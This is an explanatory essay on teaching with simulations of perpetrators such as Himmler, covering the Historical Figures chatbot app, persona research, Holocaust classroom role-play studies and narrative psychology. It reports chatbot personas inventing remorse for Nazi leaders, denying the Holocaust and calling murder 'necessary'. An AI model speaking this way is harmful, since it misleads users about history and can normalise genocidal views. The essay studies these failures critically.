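# When simulating evil historical figures teaches and when it glorifies them

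## What it means to simulate an evil historical figure

Simulating an evil historical figure means letting people question, watch or play a real person who was responsible for atrocity or mass violence. Examples include a pupil defending Stalin in a mock trial and a museum visitor talking to an actor dressed as a slave trader. More recently, people have also been able to type questions to software that answers as the perpetrator. Most people who make these simulations say they want to teach how the crimes came about. Critics fear that users will come away with a false or attractive picture of the criminal.

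### The Historical Figures app

An app called Historical Figures brought this argument to a wide public in January 2023. Sidhant Chadda, a 25-year-old software engineer at Amazon, wrote it in his spare time. It offered conversations with about 20,000 people from the past. Chadda chose people who were popular in their lifetimes because he expected the software to have the most information about them. GPT-3, a language model (a program that generates text) made by OpenAI, produced the replies. According to Mezha.Media's summary of a Motherboard article, Apple's App Store listed the app under education and rated it suitable for children aged nine and over. A conversation with Hitler cost $15.99. Every chat began with a warning that the figure might be inaccurate and that users should check the facts.

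Users soon tried simulating Nazis. One who asked about the legacy of Heinrich Himmler, the SS leader who directed the genocide of the Jews, got the reply "my actions went much further than I intended", followed by regret, according to The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History*. The real Himmler told SS generals at Posen in October 1943 that the extermination of the Jews was a page of glory in their history that would never be written. Simulations of both Himmler and the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels also denied any part in the Holocaust to other users, The Jerusalem Post reported. When NBC News tested the Hitler simulation, the app responded that killing the Jews had been a mistake but also necessary, because they had threatened Germany and Europe.

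The pattern extended beyond Germany. Futurism found that the app presented Andrew Jackson, a US president who owned almost a hundred slaves, as a champion of racial equality. Zane Cooper, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania with a master's degree in history, told The Washington Post that it was as if all these ghosts had "hired the same PR consultants". He had asked about Henry Ford's antisemitism because he expected the app to fail there. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* (2023) reports that the Ford character expressed deep regret for the anti-Jewish articles Ford had published.

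The replies went wrong in opposite directions. The simulated Himmler and Goebbels made excuses, admitting that their deeds were bad but denying full responsibility, and they expressed a remorse that neither man ever showed. The simulated Hitler justified murder, denying that it was bad, yet oddly also admitted error. A developer who guards against only one of these failures can easily produce more of the other. Chadda's own safeguard probably did, because a program that can't express Goebbels's beliefs has little left to write in his name except evasion and apology. Chadda told NBC that he deleted any output the system flagged as racist or hateful, and when Motherboard's reporter asked the simulated Goebbels how he felt about the Jews, the reply was an error message.

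Rabbi Abraham Cooper of the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation, asked whether neo-Nazis would flock to the app to talk with Hitler. Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, urged the developers to consider removing the Nazi figures. Ekaterina Babintseva, a historian of technology at Purdue University, objected to the format itself, whichever figure was simulated. She argued in Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous* that a chatbot hides its sources and presents one story, whereas historians work with several and show where each comes from.

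Chadda had two replies besides the filter. The first was that real people lie, so a Himmler who denies his guilt may be more realistic than one who recites the historical record. This is partly right, since perpetrators do lie and students can learn a good deal from catching them. But Himmler and Goebbels killed themselves in May 1945 and never stood trial, so the app had invented a defence for them. Chadda's second reply was that language models would improve and the inaccuracies would "completely go away" within a year or so. The models have improved a great deal. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 866 questions, many of which asked for an answer in the style of a particular kind of writer between 1831 and 1930. It found progress, but no model was fully persuasive.

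### Personas and older kinds of simulation

A *persona* is a character that an AI model has been instructed or trained to speak as. A *persona platform* is a service where users talk to personas made by the company or by other users. Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than a billion dollars, was among the best known until it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as Harrison Dupré reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026). Other platforms sell to schools. In *Social Studies AI Platform for K-12 Teachers*, Humy.ai advertises more than 1,200 historical figures and says teachers have built over 20,000 more.

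The user's role matters as much as the software's. In the *interview format*, the user questions the perpetrator figure without playing a character. In an *embodied role*, the user speaks or acts as the perpetrator. Classroom role-play can take either form. In a mock trial of Stalin, the pupil who plays Stalin has an embodied role, while the pupil who prosecutes him conducts an interview. Costumed interpretation also follows the interview format, with museum staff in period dress answering visitors' questions as someone of the time. Film audiences do neither, though they may still come to see events from the villain's point of view.

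These forms also differ in who controls the words. Many people read a film script before an audience hears any of it. A costumed interpreter improvises within the limits of their training, and can step out of the role when a child looks frightened or a visitor starts to applaud. A persona's reply is generated after the user asks a question, and usually only the user sees it.

AI systems can represent real people without inventing words for them. *Dimensions in Testimony*, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation, lets visitors put questions to Holocaust survivors such as Pinchas Gutter. The software picks the closest match from answers that the survivor recorded beforehand. But Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025) point out in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* that visitors get no proper answer when no recording fits. They also discuss what would change if generative AI, which composes new sentences,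 replaced the recordings.

Under a test from the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, a digital recreation of a real person is permissible if the person gave informed consent, the recreation does at least some good, users know what they are talking to, its makers have dealt with the risks, and the occasion does not call for a real human presence. A dead perpetrator cannot consent, but the test does not rule out a Himmler persona, because its conditions are sufficient for permission without all being necessary. The designer therefore has to justify the persona by its benefits and harms.

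### How a language model comes to speak as someone

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, which it learns to do from an enormous body of text. The simplest way to give it a persona is to put instructions before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. These might tell it that it is Charles Darwin, that the year is 1882, and that it should write in a certain style and know nothing of later events. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this approach with ten historical figures and five general types from their eras. The instructed model stayed in character every time it was asked for basic facts such as its name and birthplace. Another AI model graded its answers to open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, at only 59 out of 100 for being in character. Models can apparently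 reproduce a person's biographical details much more easily than their outlook. That would fit the sameness Zane Cooper noticed, though he was using a much older model.

The builder can also upload letters, speeches or books, and the software gives the model relevant passages when it answers. Humy.ai says its figures work this way and that each quotation links to its source document. This makes invented remorse less likely, but a perpetrator's documents are often propaganda. Gizmodo found a chatbot called Adolf GPT whose maker had uploaded *Mein Kampf*, Hitler's political manifesto. It would read out excerpts to anyone who asked.

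Further training has a deeper effect because it changes the model itself. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, describes Character-LLM, a method that retrains a small model to be one particular historical figure. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model on 300 sample answers per persona, its grade for staying in character rose from 59 to 87, but it rarely defended the persona's beliefs when challenged. The researchers had it assert something false that the figure would have believed, then objected that many experts disagreed. It stood by the claim only 14% of the time, though a more elaborate training method raised this to 62%. These claims were mostly about the natural world and everyday knowledge, so it is only a plausible guess that a lightly trained Himmler would also give way to a student who pushed. Modern models also know about later events, and telling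 them to forget what happened after a certain date does not reliably work, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Some researchers therefore train models only on old texts. The largest of these models include Talkie, whose texts all date from before 1930, three years before the Nazis took power. Underwood and colleagues found that such models still write less convincing answers than commercial ones.

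### Five harms that people run together

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, discussed the app in *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report it commissioned with the World Jewish Congress. The report warned that AI systems invent facts about the genocide, help people fake evidence, spread hate speech and denial, and reduce a complicated history to its best-known episodes. ChatGPT, for instance, had made up a "Holocaust by drowning". Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, spoke of a risk of "the explosive spread of antisemitism" (International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory*).

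The passage on the Historical Figures app combines several different complaints. Makhortykh lists the app among cases of people manipulating AI to rehabilitate and glorify Nazi ideology, cites the simulated Goebbels's false claim that he had tried to prevent violence against Jews, and concludes that such impersonations normalize violent ideologies. The Goebbels reply is good evidence of rehabilitation, but it contains no glorification, and a transcript cannot show whether it makes Nazism seem normal to users. The report's definition of Holocaust distortion is just as broad, covering intentional efforts to minimize the number of victims, obscure who was responsible or celebrate the genocide. Chadda intended none of this, but the app did some of it anyway. Designers therefore need narrower terms that apply regardless of intent.

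*Exculpation* is speech that removes or reduces the perpetrator's responsibility, including by inventing remorse. The standard example is the simulated Himmler's regret. The reply called his acts terrible, so it didn't praise them or make them look small or acceptable. It was still a serious falsehood, because it presented a proud organiser of genocide as a man carried away by events. *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, also argues that chatbots produce the wording of an apology but are probably not the kind of agent that can apologise.

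*Trivialization* makes an atrocity seem smaller, simpler or more bearable than it was. Offering Hitler as a $15.99 extra in a catalogue of celebrities does this before a conversation starts. A persona can also trivialize an atrocity while telling the truth about it. For example, a simulated camp commandant might admit and condemn everything he did, but describe a million murders in one friendly paragraph and then ask what else the user would like to know.

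Suppose instead that a Hitler persona accepts full responsibility, gives the correct number of dead and then argues, calmly and at length, that the Jews had been a danger to Germany. The risk is *normalization*, which makes a perpetrator's views or acts seem ordinary and acceptable. The user may leave with the impression that antisemitism is one side of a debate, even if the persona never excuses himself, minimizes the killing or asks for admiration. The NBC exchange, with its talk of necessity, was a crude example. Designers will find this harm hard to prevent because accuracy does not protect against it, and a faithful persona may well be more likely to cause it than an inaccurate one.

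*Glorification* means presenting a perpetrator or their crimes as admirable or worth imitating. The speaker need not be the perpetrator. Motherboard's reporter put the app's Jesus into a group chat with Stalin and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and asked for its opinion of them. The simulated Jesus expressed great respect for both men and admiration for "their commitment to making a difference". It never mentioned their crimes, so it neither denied nor justified them. Most deliberate glorification is less absurd, such as the personas of school shooters that admirers have built.

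The last harm, *distress to victims' communities*, can occur even when the persona says nothing false, or nothing at all. The app's 20,000 figures included Simon Wiesenthal, who survived the camps and spent decades hunting Nazis. Rabbi Abraham Cooper protested at finding him listed with the men he had pursued, according to The Daily Wire. Conversations can also cause distress. A presentation that included examples of chatbot discussions with Nazi perpetrators left the audience at an IHRA event "stunned into silence". The presentation also included a video based on *Mein Kampf* and a fake photograph of Hitler with his arm around Anne Frank, so the chats may not have been the main cause.

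### The case for doing it anyway

The educational argument for simulating perpetrators is stronger than anything Chadda offered for his app. Genocide requires many people, including officials who draw up lists, policemen who make arrests, and clerks who arrange the trains. Few of them are insane, and most can explain why they take part. They believe the victims are a threat, want promotion, or are afraid of looking weak in front of the others. Nazi leaders such as Himmler, who had a diploma in agriculture, and Goebbels, who had a doctorate in literature, could also explain at length why they thought their actions were right.

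People taking part in the early stages of an atrocity see their actions as self-defence, tidy administration or going along with colleagues for one more week. A student who knows evil historical figures only as monsters, and has never followed their reasoning from the inside, has little chance of recognising it in a politician, a friend or themselves. The student needs *historical perspective-taking*, which means explaining a past person's choices by that person's circumstances and beliefs, without having to approve of those choices.

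Survivors' testimony shows what the perpetrators did and much about how the system worked, but survivors did not hear what the perpetrators told themselves. Kozlovski and Makhortykh note that interest in the testimony of perpetrators and bystanders has grown, alongside interest in that of survivors. A simulated interview seems to add something to testimony because a student can interrupt. She can ask Himmler what he means by "decent", show him a document, and keep questioning him until his reasoning breaks down.

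All of this depends on the persona giving the man's actual reasons. An apologetic Himmler would teach a student nothing about how anyone comes to organise a genocide. But a persona that fluently explains Himmler's real reasons to a fourteen-year-old is also the one most likely to normalise his views. Even if understanding perpetrators is valuable, it doesn't follow that chatting with a machine that imitates one is valuable too. Leading guidelines on Holocaust teaching already warn against role-play. A class can read Himmler's Posen speech with a teacher in the room, so a persona has to teach something that the speech and the teacher do not.

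## Deciding whether a lesson needs a simulation

Whether a lesson needs a simulation depends on what students should learn from it. The Posen speech is enough if they need Himmler's own words. A survivor's testimony will teach them what deportation did to a family better than anything a persona or a classmate could improvise. If students have read the sources without thinking hard about them, they may only need a discussion.

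A simulation can respond to what a student asks or decides. This could help with a few goals, such as practising how to question someone evasive, or seeing that people in 1932 acted without knowing what would happen next. It might also get bored students to do the reading. Holocaust educators were debating whether simulations are worth their drawbacks long before chatbots could imitate figures such as Goebbels.

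### The case against simulation

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum tells teachers to avoid simulating the Holocaust. Its guidance, which also appears in the Georgia Commission on the Holocaust's *Guidelines for Teaching About the Holocaust*, calls the practice "pedagogically unsound" however carefully the teacher prepares. The museum argues that students often forget the purpose of the lesson and come away thinking they know what it was like to suffer in the Holocaust or even to take part in it. After a third-grade class in Washington, DC, staged a re-enactment, the museum called re-enactments "for students of any age or purpose" irresponsible, according to JNS's *US Holocaust museum advises Holocaust education after DC school reenactment scandal*.

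The Anti-Defamation League's *Why Simulation Activities Should Not Be Used* warns that these exercises can reinforce negative views of the victims, upset students who identify with them, and put other students in the position of defending the oppressors. A version with the same title for Echoes & Reflections, a Holocaust-education partnership, adds that students know how the story ends, while the people they imitate did not. Asking a student what she would have done is therefore artificial, and it passes judgement on people who often had no good option.

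Samuel Totten, who wrote an early version of the museum's guidelines with William Parsons, made the harshest criticism. In a 2000 article, he argued that teachers who use simulations are minimizing, simplifying and distorting the Holocaust, and "possibly even 'denying'" it. Schweber (2003), in *Simulating Survival*, quotes this and finds it egregious because it ignores the teacher's intent. She has a point, since deniers claim the murders did not happen and even a teacher who runs a bad simulation is teaching that they did.

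Schweber, an education researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also noticed that the critics make two kinds of claim. Some are about representation. The critics say that any simulation of starvation or mass murder is a false picture because no classroom contains them, and that turning them into a game is disrespectful whatever anyone learns. Other claims are about effects, such as that students will think they know what it was like, forget the point, or go home distressed.

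Comparing a simulation with the history can show whether it represents the past accurately, without a survey of students. Völz (2021), in *The “Games” People Play*, makes this comparison for a published role-play about the Danish Jews. Students form a family of five and learn that deportation is coming. The father, labelled the decision maker in the instructions, chooses between running, hiding and staying, with no information about where the family might run to or hide. Each choice leads to a fixed outcome. Real families weighed dozens of considerations, so the exercise misrepresents their decisions. Völz points out that it can also make the father look responsible for his family's fate when the Nazis were.

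Claims about how simulations affect students need evidence from students, and the museum and the ADL cite none alongside their warnings. Völz finds that the literature overwhelmingly rejects Holocaust simulations, but also that articles recommending them as "best practice" tend to leave out how students reacted. An exercise's accuracy doesn't determine its effects, either. A student may learn something from a crude exercise if she knows that it is crude, and an accurate one may still thrill somebody. Totten objects equally to students believing they have experienced what a victim went through and to their believing they understand the victims' suffering better. As Schweber says, the first belief is naive, but history teachers should want students to understand better.

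IHRA's *Recommendations for Teaching and Learning About the Holocaust* (2019) are less absolute, advising caution with role-play partly because the power and even the "glamour" of the Nazis may excite some young people. They also tell teachers not to explain the perpetrators away as "inhuman monsters". Students should ask instead how loving fathers and husbands could commit murder.

Both pieces of advice are hard to follow at once, because a Himmler who seems human may also win some sympathy. The IHRA resolves this by having students study the perpetrators' motives in depth but from the outside, through primary sources, case studies and biographies. Teachers who still want role-play can use what it calls "observer positions", such as having students write as a journalist from a neutral country. The interview format keeps the student in roughly that position, but the IHRA was not writing about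 software that answers as Himmler and can argue with the student.

### A semester of playing Jews under the Nazis

Schweber's own study is the most detailed account of how a Holocaust simulation affects a class. She expected to confirm the critics' views and admits she arrived "mostly sure of my answers". In 1997 she observed and recorded every session of a course on the Second World War at an American high school, surveyed the students at the start and end, and interviewed eight of them repeatedly. She reports on four of those eight, using pseudonyms throughout.

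The teacher, Ms Bess, had developed her simulation from a board game called *Gestapo*. She wanted to humble students who told her that they would have hidden, or that it would never have happened to them. Each student played a Jew in Germany, starting in 1932, and also had to follow the fates of one or two "Cherished Ones", who were relatives or friends. There were sixty characters in all, one for every 100,000 of the six million dead.

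The simulation interrupted ordinary lessons without warning. In a roll call, students raced around the room to find the envelopes with their numbers, and the slowest could lose a character. They paid fines in dimes, rolled a die to learn which country they could flee to, and recited long quotations from memory to stay in hiding. Ms Bess announced where and how each character died. She intended a quarter of the characters to survive, to match the share of European Jews who did, but she miscounted and sixteen survived. Students whose characters survived could skip questions on the final exam.

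Ms Bess ran the persecution herself and no student played a Nazi, though she made some students play Jews who carried out German orders. Isaiah became head of the *Judenrat*, the Jewish council that the Germans set up to administer a ghetto, and had to hand over names. Adrienne refused to be a kapo, a prisoner in charge of other prisoners, and the class argued about whether she was right.

Of the 23 students who took the final survey, 22 said they had enjoyed learning about the Holocaust by simulation. Schweber also asked students to identify eight terms before and after the course, and the average number they got right rose from 2.73 to 5.9.

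The interviews partly ease the museum's main worry. Vanessa, whose character survived, said in the first weeks that she "could never feel how they did", and the one student who disliked the method gave much the same reason. Schweber concludes that the students could tell the simulation from the real events. But Vanessa later said she felt sadder because "I kind of experienced it", so the distinction may have been a little less clear than Schweber suggests.

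The simulation seems to have done what Ms Bess wanted. James had mocked classmates whose characters were still alive, but he ended up saying that if it happened today "we wouldn't even know it until it was too late". Echoes & Reflections is right that nobody can know what they would have done, and a simulation can apparently teach that.

### What went wrong in Ms Bess's class

Most students defined the Judenrat as one person. Ms Bess had dictated the correct definition, but they remembered Isaiah from the simulation. The mistake is small, but it suggests that when a simulation conflicts with a correct statement, students may remember the simulation instead.

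The bigger failure was that none of the four students Schweber reports on could explain why the Nazis targeted Jews. Calypso thought antisemitism had probably started with the Nazi party. James guessed that Jews made a handy scapegoat because "they had a lot of business and money and stuff", which is an old antisemitic idea. Schweber thinks the gap came from the simulation's success in getting the class to see Jews as ordinary people, although two of the four had begun the course with negative associations with the word "Jew". Ms Bess achieved this by making the Jewish characters very similar to the students, but in doing so she passed over what had set Jews apart in Europe, including the long history of hatred against them.

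The study's most useful finding for anyone designing a perpetrator figure is probably that the class felt what it is like to be subject to arbitrary power but learned very little about what the people wielding it believed. An interview with a perpetrator or a few pages of Nazi propaganda with a historian's notes might fill that gap.

Playing the persecutor also damaged Ms Bess's relationship with her students. In one session she sent Adrienne's character to Bergen-Belsen. James yelled "Kill her!" and Adrienne pleaded. Ms Bess asked Isaiah whether he disagreed with the choice, and when he said yes, she replied, "Then you're dead." Another student, Desmond, asked whether she was acting like Hitler "or are you just like a person", and Vanessa didn't want to talk to her afterwards.

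Calypso had a worse time. She had brought into the simulation a boyfriend who had been killed in a shooting in real life. Ms Bess "killed" him again after a roll call that Calypso could not win, because she still had the envelope she was supposed to be looking for. Ms Bess only found out who he was when she read a draft of Schweber's study. Calypso still thought the simulation had been worthwhile, but she felt estranged from her teacher. Schweber considers this loss of trust the most serious problem.

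The study had no comparison group. The same students were also hearing lectures, reading oral histories and watching films about the ghettos and camps, so the simulation may have contributed little to their better scores. They had also chosen the course, many because they already liked the teacher. The study can still show that a simulation does not have to trivialize the Holocaust in students' eyes, and that even a gifted teacher can do harm with one without noticing.

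Schweber came away impressed by Ms Bess and less sure of her old objections, but she still does not advocate using simulations to teach the Holocaust. She thinks the details of a simulation matter more than the format. She guesses that a long, richly detailed one trivializes the Holocaust less than a short one, because students can see that they are inside a fiction and how far it is from the real events. If she is right, a ten-minute chat with a persona is more likely to trivialize the Holocaust than a semester of *Gestapo*.

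### Debriefing

*Debriefing* is a guided discussion after a simulation, in which participants leave their roles and examine what happened. The IHRA wants a debriefing after any role-play because teachers need to find out how students responded to the material.

Ms Bess's debrief was short. She invited the survivors to thank whoever had helped them, and the students whose characters had died did not share their reactions. One boy, Pepe, hesitated because he half expected Ms Bess to go back into character and punish him, then admitted that he had never paid his emigration fee. The class laughed, and nobody discussed whether cheating to survive was wrong. The final exam asked how many people *in class* had died on a death march, treating the simulation's events as history.

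Schweber calls this a minor missed opportunity in a course otherwise full of moral discussion. That seems generous, because a longer debriefing would have been the obvious place to discover that students thought the Judenrat was one man and didn't know where antisemitism came from.

Her account suggests an order for doing it better. The teacher first ends the simulation so clearly that nobody is still afraid of the persecutor. Then everyone says what happened to them and how they reacted, including those who lost early or hated it. Next, the class checks the simulation against historical documents to sort out which parts really happened, which came from the rules, and what was missing. Isaiah's class could have read about how a real council worked and compared that with his lonely job. Questions about the present come last, after the class understands the history.

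When a lesson uses an AI persona, a person should lead this discussion, with the transcript available. If the same software speaks as Himmler and then, as a friendly tutor, asks what the student learned, it takes on the double role that made Pepe hesitate. The student may reasonably wonder whether the tutor or the character is asking.

It isn't clear how much debriefing helps. Schweber watched one class with one short debriefing, so she could not compare it with a better one or with none. The argument for debriefing is mostly that a teacher would not hear about the mistakes without it.

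### Evidence from Reacting to the Past

Research with comparison groups comes mainly from university courses on less terrible subjects. *Reacting to the Past* is a series of historical role-playing games that Mark Carnes, a historian at Barnard College, began developing in the 1990s. Students take roles in a historical crisis, such as the trial of Galileo or the debates over Indian independence, and argue from texts their characters would have known (Powers, Burney and Carnes, *Reacting to the Past*). Most students belong to factions with fixed aims, and they give speeches and write papers to win over the "indeterminates", characters who have not made up their minds.

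A Reacting student has to understand an argument well enough to make it, whereas Ms Bess's students in *Gestapo* mostly had things done to them and could save a life with a dime or by spotting something quickly.

Carnes and his co-authors are enthusiastic about the games. They report that 94% of some fifty instructors who had taught them thought them effective, but a figure around that high is to be expected because these instructors had chosen to teach them. A better-known study, *All the World's a Stage?* (Stroessner, Beckerman and Whittaker, 2009), drew on research that the Reacting Consortium, an association of colleges that use the games, dates to 1999–2006. *Impact of Reacting to the Past and Effect of Role* (Bledsoe and Richardson, 2022) reports the study's results. Reacting students gained in self-esteem, in emotional empathy (feeling what others feel) and in the belief that people's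 characteristics can change. Highly empathic students tended to enjoy the games less, as did those who dislike the attention that disagreement brings, though their grades did not suffer. A game about genocide might well be even harder on highly empathic students.

These are welcome changes, but none of them shows that a student can explain why someone in the past acted as they did. Bledsoe and Richardson came a little closer to showing this. They surveyed 135 students before and after a Reacting game and, over the same weeks, 66 students in the same or similar courses that didn't use Reacting. The researchers found instructors who already used the games and then looked for comparable classes, so students were not randomly assigned.

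The clearest gain was in *self-efficacy*, students' confidence that they could do things like make a speech, argue a position or write a paper. On a five-point scale, it rose from 3.75 to 4.04 among Reacting students and from 3.70 to 3.82 in the comparison group. Only the first rise was statistically significant, but the researchers tested each group separately, which does not establish that the groups differed. The two rises differed by only 0.17 of a point.

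Perspective-taking did not change in either group. Bledsoe and Richardson had predicted that it would, because a debater needs to understand the other side. They measured it with questions about everyday habits, such as looking at everybody's side of a disagreement, so a student could have come to understand a Confucian minister much better without scoring any higher. Existing scales for historical perspective-taking suit this purpose better. Still, this is a null result on the benefit people most often claim for role-play.

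The other results are mixed. Women in Reacting courses thought they had improved more than women in the comparison courses at writing, working together and weighing alternative views, while men reported an advantage only in working together. These were students' own estimates, and nobody graded their work. The paper concludes that Reacting students were more engaged, but this rests only on their reports of coming to class more and helping other students more. They rated their overall engagement and enjoyment almost the same as the comparison group did, and were noticeably less sure what their course expected of them (3.61 against 4.40). They also thought they had learned least from the reflective essay, the part most like a written debriefing. Students are not always good judges of what taught them something, but a teacher should expect some resistance to reflection after the game.

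Earlier studies that Bledsoe and Richardson review are more favourable. One of them, by Olwell and Stevens (2015), found gains in learning and historical thinking, although some students said they engaged less with the reading than in traditional courses. Students may also distort history to win. An article from the American Historical Association describes a student, Juan, in a game about the trial of Anne Hutchinson, a religious dissenter in colonial Massachusetts. He reworked his materials into a story about immigrants surviving in a hostile world, and classmates told him it was ridiculous. The article treats this as a lesson in how elusive historical truth is, which is reasonable when the subject is Puritan theology, but a student who invented new motives for Himmler would be doing what the Historical Figures app did.

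None of this transfers easily to perpetrators of genocide. The closest subject in Bledsoe and Richardson's study was the removal of the Cherokee from their lands. About a third of the Reacting students debated it, but the study doesn't report results for each game. The comparison classes also used a mixture of lectures, discussion and other activities. So a teacher choosing between a game and a well-taught set of documents on the same subject can't tell from this study which would work better.

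### Choosing between a source packet and a simulation

A *source packet* is a short set of documents and testimony, with discussion questions and notes on who produced each item and why. It should be the default, because it is easier to check than a simulation and nobody has to play a murderer. It also has risks. The IHRA notes that the Nazis produced much of the surviving evidence, and Schweber realised after her first years of teaching that her students had seen Jews only in propaganda or as degraded victims. A packet about Himmler needs to include sources by Jews, some of them from before the war.

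A teacher or designer could then decide as follows:

1. Write down the question students should be able to answer at the end, and what a good answer would contain. "Understand Himmler" is too vague. "How could Himmler describe mass murder as decent?" will do.
2. Teach it with the packet first. If students can answer the question, stop there.
3. If they can't, find out what was missing. Students who lack background need more background. If they are bored, try a livelier discussion before anything riskier. A simulation is worth considering if they need practice at pressing someone who answers back, or at making decisions without hindsight.
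4. Check that the class can do it safely. Students should know the basic history beforehand and be able to opt out without giving a reason, and the teacher they rely on should not play the persecutor. If time runs short, cut the simulation before the debriefing.
5. Where possible, give one class the packet and a similar class the packet plus the simulation, and ask both the question from step 1.

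In some cases there is no need to go beyond the packet:

- The lesson is about what victims suffered. Testimony does this better, and it is where the objections to simulation are strongest.
- The exact words matter, as they do with an order or a speech.
- The perpetrator left little record of his reasons, so a simulation would have to invent them.
- Students don't yet know where the hatred came from. Ms Bess's class shows that a simulation can leave that gap wide open.
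- The children are young, or there is only a single lesson.
- Nobody will be able to read the conversations afterwards and correct them.

That leaves a fairly small group of older students who know the history, have read the documents, and still have questions the documents don't answer.

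## How stories change what people feel about villains

A student who spends an hour questioning a Himmler persona may come away understanding him better, disliking him less, or both. Most of what psychologists know about responses to villains comes from studies of stories, and a chat is only partly a story. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) defines a narrative as having characters, events that happen over time, and causal links between those events. The persona tells a story when it describes how a chicken farmer came to run the SS, but not when it only mentions his diploma in agriculture. The research should apply at least to the persona's storytelling.

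### Understanding, liking, identifying and wanting to be like

Suppose the student is reading about Himmler's career. She understands him if she can explain why he thought his decisions were right, and she likes him if she feels some warmth towards him. *Identification* means taking a character's point of view and sharing their goals and feelings while following a story. She identifies with Himmler if she briefly hopes he will outmanoeuvre a rival. *Wishful identification* means wanting to be like a character. For example, she might wish she were as organised or as feared as Himmler.

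People who feel one of these responses to a hero tend to feel the others too, but with a villain they can feel one without the rest. A historian may understand Himmler better than anyone in the class and still loathe him. Green and Appel note that audiences can find a morally dubious character gripping without liking him. A teacher wants the student to understand Himmler, but worries that the other three responses might come with that understanding.

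Researchers sometimes combine different responses to a character into one score. *'How Did That Make You Feel?'*, a study of a video about genetic testing for cancer risk, averaged four ratings from Latina viewers into a single identification score: how much they liked the main character, Rosa, how similar they were to her, how well they felt they knew her, and how much they wished they were like her. This does little harm with Rosa, because she is meant to be a role model. With Himmler, a student who felt she knew him well could get the same score as a student who wanted to be him, though only the second would be a cause for concern.

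### How absorption in a story changes beliefs

*Transportation* is absorption in a story, when a reader's attention, feelings and mental imagery are all focused on it. The psychologist Richard Gerrig compared the reader to a traveller who loses touch with home for a while and returns somewhat changed. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) introduced a questionnaire based on this comparison. Readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, including statements about whether they were mentally involved in the story, whether their mind wandered, and how vividly they could picture particular characters.

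Green and Brock suggested three ways absorption could change beliefs. An absorbed reader argues less with what they read, because disbelief takes effort and would interrupt the story. A vivid story also resembles direct experience, which shapes attitudes strongly. And readers who come to care about a character may give more weight to what that character believes or goes through.

The main test used a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl, Katie, to death in a shopping mall. In the first experiment, 97 students read it and answered questions about violence, psychiatric patients and whether the world is just. The half who were more absorbed in the story thought stabbings were more common and rated Katie more favourably than the other half did. They also wanted tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, scoring 95.93 out of 120 against 87.45, but this difference fell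 just short of statistical significance.

Green and Brock found fairly good evidence that absorption in the story helped change readers' beliefs. To check whether people who already believed the world was violent had found the story more absorbing, they tested 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded weeks earlier. Those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a later experiment with 258 readers, they used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and the readers' beliefs ended up further from the story's.

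Nobody rated the killer, so the experiments can't show whether absorption makes people like a villain. The readers' harsher views of psychiatric patients suggest that absorption doesn't automatically create sympathy for a story's characters. It seems to strengthen whatever the story implies, and this story implied that the killer should never have been out unsupervised. With a persona, by contrast, the killer tells the story himself.

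Green and Brock also told some readers that the story was journalism and others that it was fiction. They put the label in bold at the top and formatted the text to look like a newspaper or a literary magazine. The label didn't affect how absorbed readers were and had almost no effect on their beliefs. About a third of the readers misremembered the label or didn't know it, but the results were much the same among those who got it right, except that those who knew they had read fiction thought violence was *more* common. Telling users that a persona's words are invented is still honest, but a designer shouldn't count on it to stop those words from having an effect.

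### How identification works, and what limits it

In 2001, the communication researcher Jonathan Cohen described identification as a "loss of self-awareness", in which a strong emotional and mental connection with a character temporarily replaces a person's awareness of themselves. Questionnaires based on his work measure whether people shared the character's feelings, saw events as the character did, understood the character's reasons and wanted the character to succeed. In a study of perpetrators, researchers should score the question about reasons separately, so that learning Himmler's reasons isn't confused with the problem of wanting him to succeed.

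Identifying with a character could change people's beliefs because people who adopt a character's goals for a while also try out the beliefs that make sense of those goals. Green and Appel cite several studies in which identification helped to explain changes in attitude. Telling a story from a character's point of view tends to increase identification with that character, and a persona always does this because it speaks as "I". However, "I" had only a small advantage over "he" in a pooled analysis of 16 health-promotion experiments.

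Green and Appel also report that readers took on the perspective of a character from another social group more fully when they learned late in the story that the character belonged to that group. Some teachers might like to let a class chat with a charming official and only then reveal that he is Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the camps. The surprise could teach students something about charm, but they may also have spent half an hour on his side. Green and Appel report too that intelligent and attractive characters are the most likely to evoke wishful identification. Current language models write fluent, clever prose by default, so a persona can easily be more impressive than the man was.

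Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support the general theory. Green and Appel describe one by van Laer and colleagues, covering 76 articles, which found that people who were more absorbed in a story had beliefs and attitudes closer to it. Just being told a story has a modest effect on average, correlating at about 0.17 with matching beliefs and about 0.19 with matching attitudes. With an effect that size, nearly two-thirds of the people who heard a story would end up closer to its message than the average person who hadn't, compared with half if stories had no effect. Most studies measured the effect immediately or soon afterwards, and many were about health or advertising.

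Identification may also explain only a little of this. *Cinematic narrative transportation and prosocial tendencies in college students* surveyed students about *Dying to Survive*, a film whose hero begins as a profit-minded merchant and ends up helping the sick. Students who were more absorbed in the film reported more willingness to help others, but identification with the hero accounted for under 3% of that link.

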